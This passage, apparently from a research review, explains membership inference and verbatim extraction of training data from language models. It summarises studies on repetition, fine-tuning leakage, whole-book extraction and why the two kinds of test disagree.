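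Repetition made detection easier. For scientific papers, the average effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, up to the maximum of 32. The share of members found at a false positive rate of 1% rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. These percentages are rough because each number of copies had only about 100 pairs.

The final model alone does not show how much was forgotten. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 steps initially gained 0.084 nats per token and kept at most 21% of that gain. Documents inserted after step 20,000 gained only 0.022, because the learning rate was falling towards zero, but kept 82%. Both groups therefore ended with a gain of about 0.018. Hayes and colleagues, by contrast, found that passages seen late in training were more exposed. In their experiments the learning rate fell only to a tenth of its peak, which may explain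 the difference.

Further training to make the model follow instructions weakened the evidence but did not remove it. After the official procedure, which includes reinforcement learning, 89% of the average effect remained and the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. Banaei and colleagues studied only one model and could not repeat its main pretraining stage of 4 trillion tokens. A document from early in that stage may leave a weaker trace.

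### Fine-tuning brings back strong leakage

Fine-tuning data tends to be easier to identify than pretraining data, because developers often fine-tune for several passes on a small dataset. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on XSum news articles. Their attack had an AUC of 0.895 after one epoch and 0.957 after three. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found 54% of members after the first epoch and 90% after the third.

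One membership inference attack compares a fine-tuned model with the public model it was fine-tuned from, using only the tokens that the fine-tuned model still predicts wrongly. In each training step, the push towards the correct token is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gives that token. The push is 18 times as strong at q = 0.1 as at q = 0.95, so training on a passage has its clearest effect on tokens the model predicts poorly. The attacker divides the sum of the increases in log-probability at these tokens by the sum of the decreases. A high ratio suggests that the passage was in the fine-tuning data.

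Another of their experiments shows how much fine-tuning can differ from pretraining. They trained the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, for three passes over 10,000 sequences of 128 tokens. This dataset contains about 20 million bits of raw text, or 0.16 bits per parameter, compared with about 312 bits per parameter in pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter. The model therefore has ample capacity to store it. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 83% of members from XSum and 66% from Wikipedia text, compared with 31% and 17.5% for the best earlier attack.

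Leakage depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. Training only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, reduced the share of XSum training examples identified from 83% to 1.5% for the small GPT-2 and from 99% to 18% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. LoRA may protect the data partly by fitting them less closely, which could also limit what the model learns from them.

Fine-tuning also leaves a trace in models with architectures other than the transformer. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise members of the fine-tuning set from the outputs of fine-tuned transformers. Its AUC averaged 0.908 on transformers it had not seen and ranged from 0.936 to 0.972 on three models with other architectures (Mamba, RWKV-4 and RecurrentGemma).

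### What makes text extractable

Extraction requires much more than a detectable trace. In the usual test, the model receives 50 tokens from a training passage and must produce the next 50 exactly. The probability of success is the product of the model's probabilities for the 50 correct tokens. If each has a probability of 90%, the model reproduces the passage about once in 200 attempts. At 50% per token, it would need about 10¹⁵ attempts.

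Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, summarise an earlier finding by Carlini and others that extraction increases with model size, the number of times a text appears in the training data and the length of the prompt. A larger model can fit more details of its training text, and a longer prompt leaves fewer plausible continuations.

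Repetition has a large effect on extraction because the probability of an exact match is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small gains per token compound. In the OLMo 2 experiment, one copy of a scientific paper raised its log-probability by about 0.023 nats per token, eight copies by about 0.159 and 32 copies by about 0.726. Over 50 tokens, one copy multiplies the probability of an exact match by about 3, eight copies by about 3,000 and 32 copies by about 6 × 10¹⁵. The chance of extraction grows exponentially with the number of copies, while the membership signal grows in proportion to it. This is only an illustration, because it applies an average over whole papers to a single passage. But Che and colleagues also found a steep rise when they fine-tuned a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The counterfactual memorisation of planted strings was 0.007 with one copy,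 0.035 with two, 0.178 with four and 0.552 with eight.

These patterns are less regular for personal data. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on about 26,000 German hospital discharge summaries. The task was to write follow-up plans, so patients' names appeared only in the inputs. The researchers then prompted the models with the text before a name. Extraction success rose sharply as the prompt grew from 25 to 50 tokens and changed little after that.

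Szep and colleagues found that how often a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only at a learning rate ten times higher. The researchers suggest that the surrounding text and a name's usefulness for the task affect memorisation more than repetition does.

The effect of model size in this study is hard to separate from guessing. Given the preceding text and the first letter of the name, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters produced the right name 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after it. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the count fell from 83 before fine-tuning to 48 after it. The models had presumably never seen these private records before fine-tuning, so the names they got right at that stage must have come from clues in the prompt and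 knowledge of common names. A count of correct names therefore overstates memorisation unless researchers subtract the names the original model can guess.

### Whole books in models that memorise little on average

An average extraction rate can hide complete copies of particular works. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a model's 100 million training passages is extractable. Those 10,000 passages could be scattered across the whole dataset, or they could make up ten entire books of 1,000 passages each. The average is the same in both cases, but the second would matter much more to the writers whose entire books could be extracted.

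Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation book by book. They tested 14 models with public parameters on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers are known to have used for training. For each book, they moved a 100-token window ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. At each position, they calculated the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would generate exactly the next 50.

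A passage counted as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. This standard is strict because the correct tokens must have an average probability of about 87%. One run of the model over the passage gives all the probabilities, so generating thousands of samples is unnecessary.

Cooper and colleagues found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some of them almost entirely, including *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from its first few words, without random sampling.

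It is not fully clear why a model memorises some texts and not others. Famous books probably occur in the training data many times, as full copies and as quotations, so a model can fit them almost perfectly without coming close to fitting the rest of its data. The need to memorise rare examples cannot explain why models memorise these books, which are among the best known.

### Why extraction and membership tests disagree

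Hayes and colleagues checked whether the passages most exposed to their membership attack were also extractable. The attack had correctly placed 713 members in its top 1,000. The easiest of these to extract had a probability of about one in 100,000 per attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of producing it.

Membership inference and extraction use different baselines. A membership attack tests whether the model predicts a passage better than it would have without training on it. A drop in the passage's loss from 2.50 to 2.48 nats per token may give the attack some evidence, but the model would still produce 50 tokens of the passage with a probability of only about 10⁻⁵⁴. The loss would have to be about 0.14 nats per token to meet the standard for extraction that Cooper and colleagues used.

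Text can also be extractable when membership is hard to infer. A model may reproduce a standard software licence or a famous speech because it has seen hundreds of copies. Any one document containing that text then has little effect on the model's predictions, so a membership test on that document has little to detect. Che and colleagues showed mathematically that low memorisation scores do not rule out extraction, or the reverse, and their result covers more extreme cases of the same mismatch.

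Membership scores also help little with extraction. Al Sahili and colleagues had the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo generate 20 continuations for each of 1,000 training passages, then used various membership scores to pick the true one. With the best method of generating candidates, choosing the most probable continuation was right for 51% of the passages. Most of the membership scores did about as well, and some did worse. Because the benchmark was designed for extraction, the 51% does not indicate how much training text is extractable in general.

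### What uncontrolled observation cannot show

Outsiders who test a commercial model usually have no list of its training documents and no copy of the model trained without the document in question. They have to choose their own non-members, and any difference between these and the members can be mistaken for evidence of membership. Das and others, cited by Banaei and colleagues, beat published attacks on several benchmarks with classifiers that did not use the language model at all.

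Matching documents by date alone would not solve this problem. In the OLMo 2 experiment, scientific papers that the researchers never inserted still gained 0.042 nats per token, because the model had trained on other papers. That is almost twice the additional effect of inserting a paper. When the researchers compared 13 of these unseen papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials, and testing more papers would make this false result look more certain.

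A negative result is equally hard to interpret. Attacks without a comparison model performed close to chance even on documents that had measurably changed the model, so their failure to detect a document does not show that it was absent from training.

Successful extraction gives firmer evidence than membership inference. If a model produces a long and distinctive passage word for word, it must have trained on that text in some form. But the output does not show whether the text came from a pirated book, a licensed copy or quotations on many websites, or whether removing one of these sources would have prevented the copying. A failed extraction does not show that the developer left the text out of the training data.

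A reliable membership test must compare the suspected text with one that differs from it only by chance. A developer can create this comparison by randomly assigning documents to training. An author can do so only before the developer collects the data, for example by writing two equivalent versions of a passage, publishing one chosen by a coin flip and keeping the other private.
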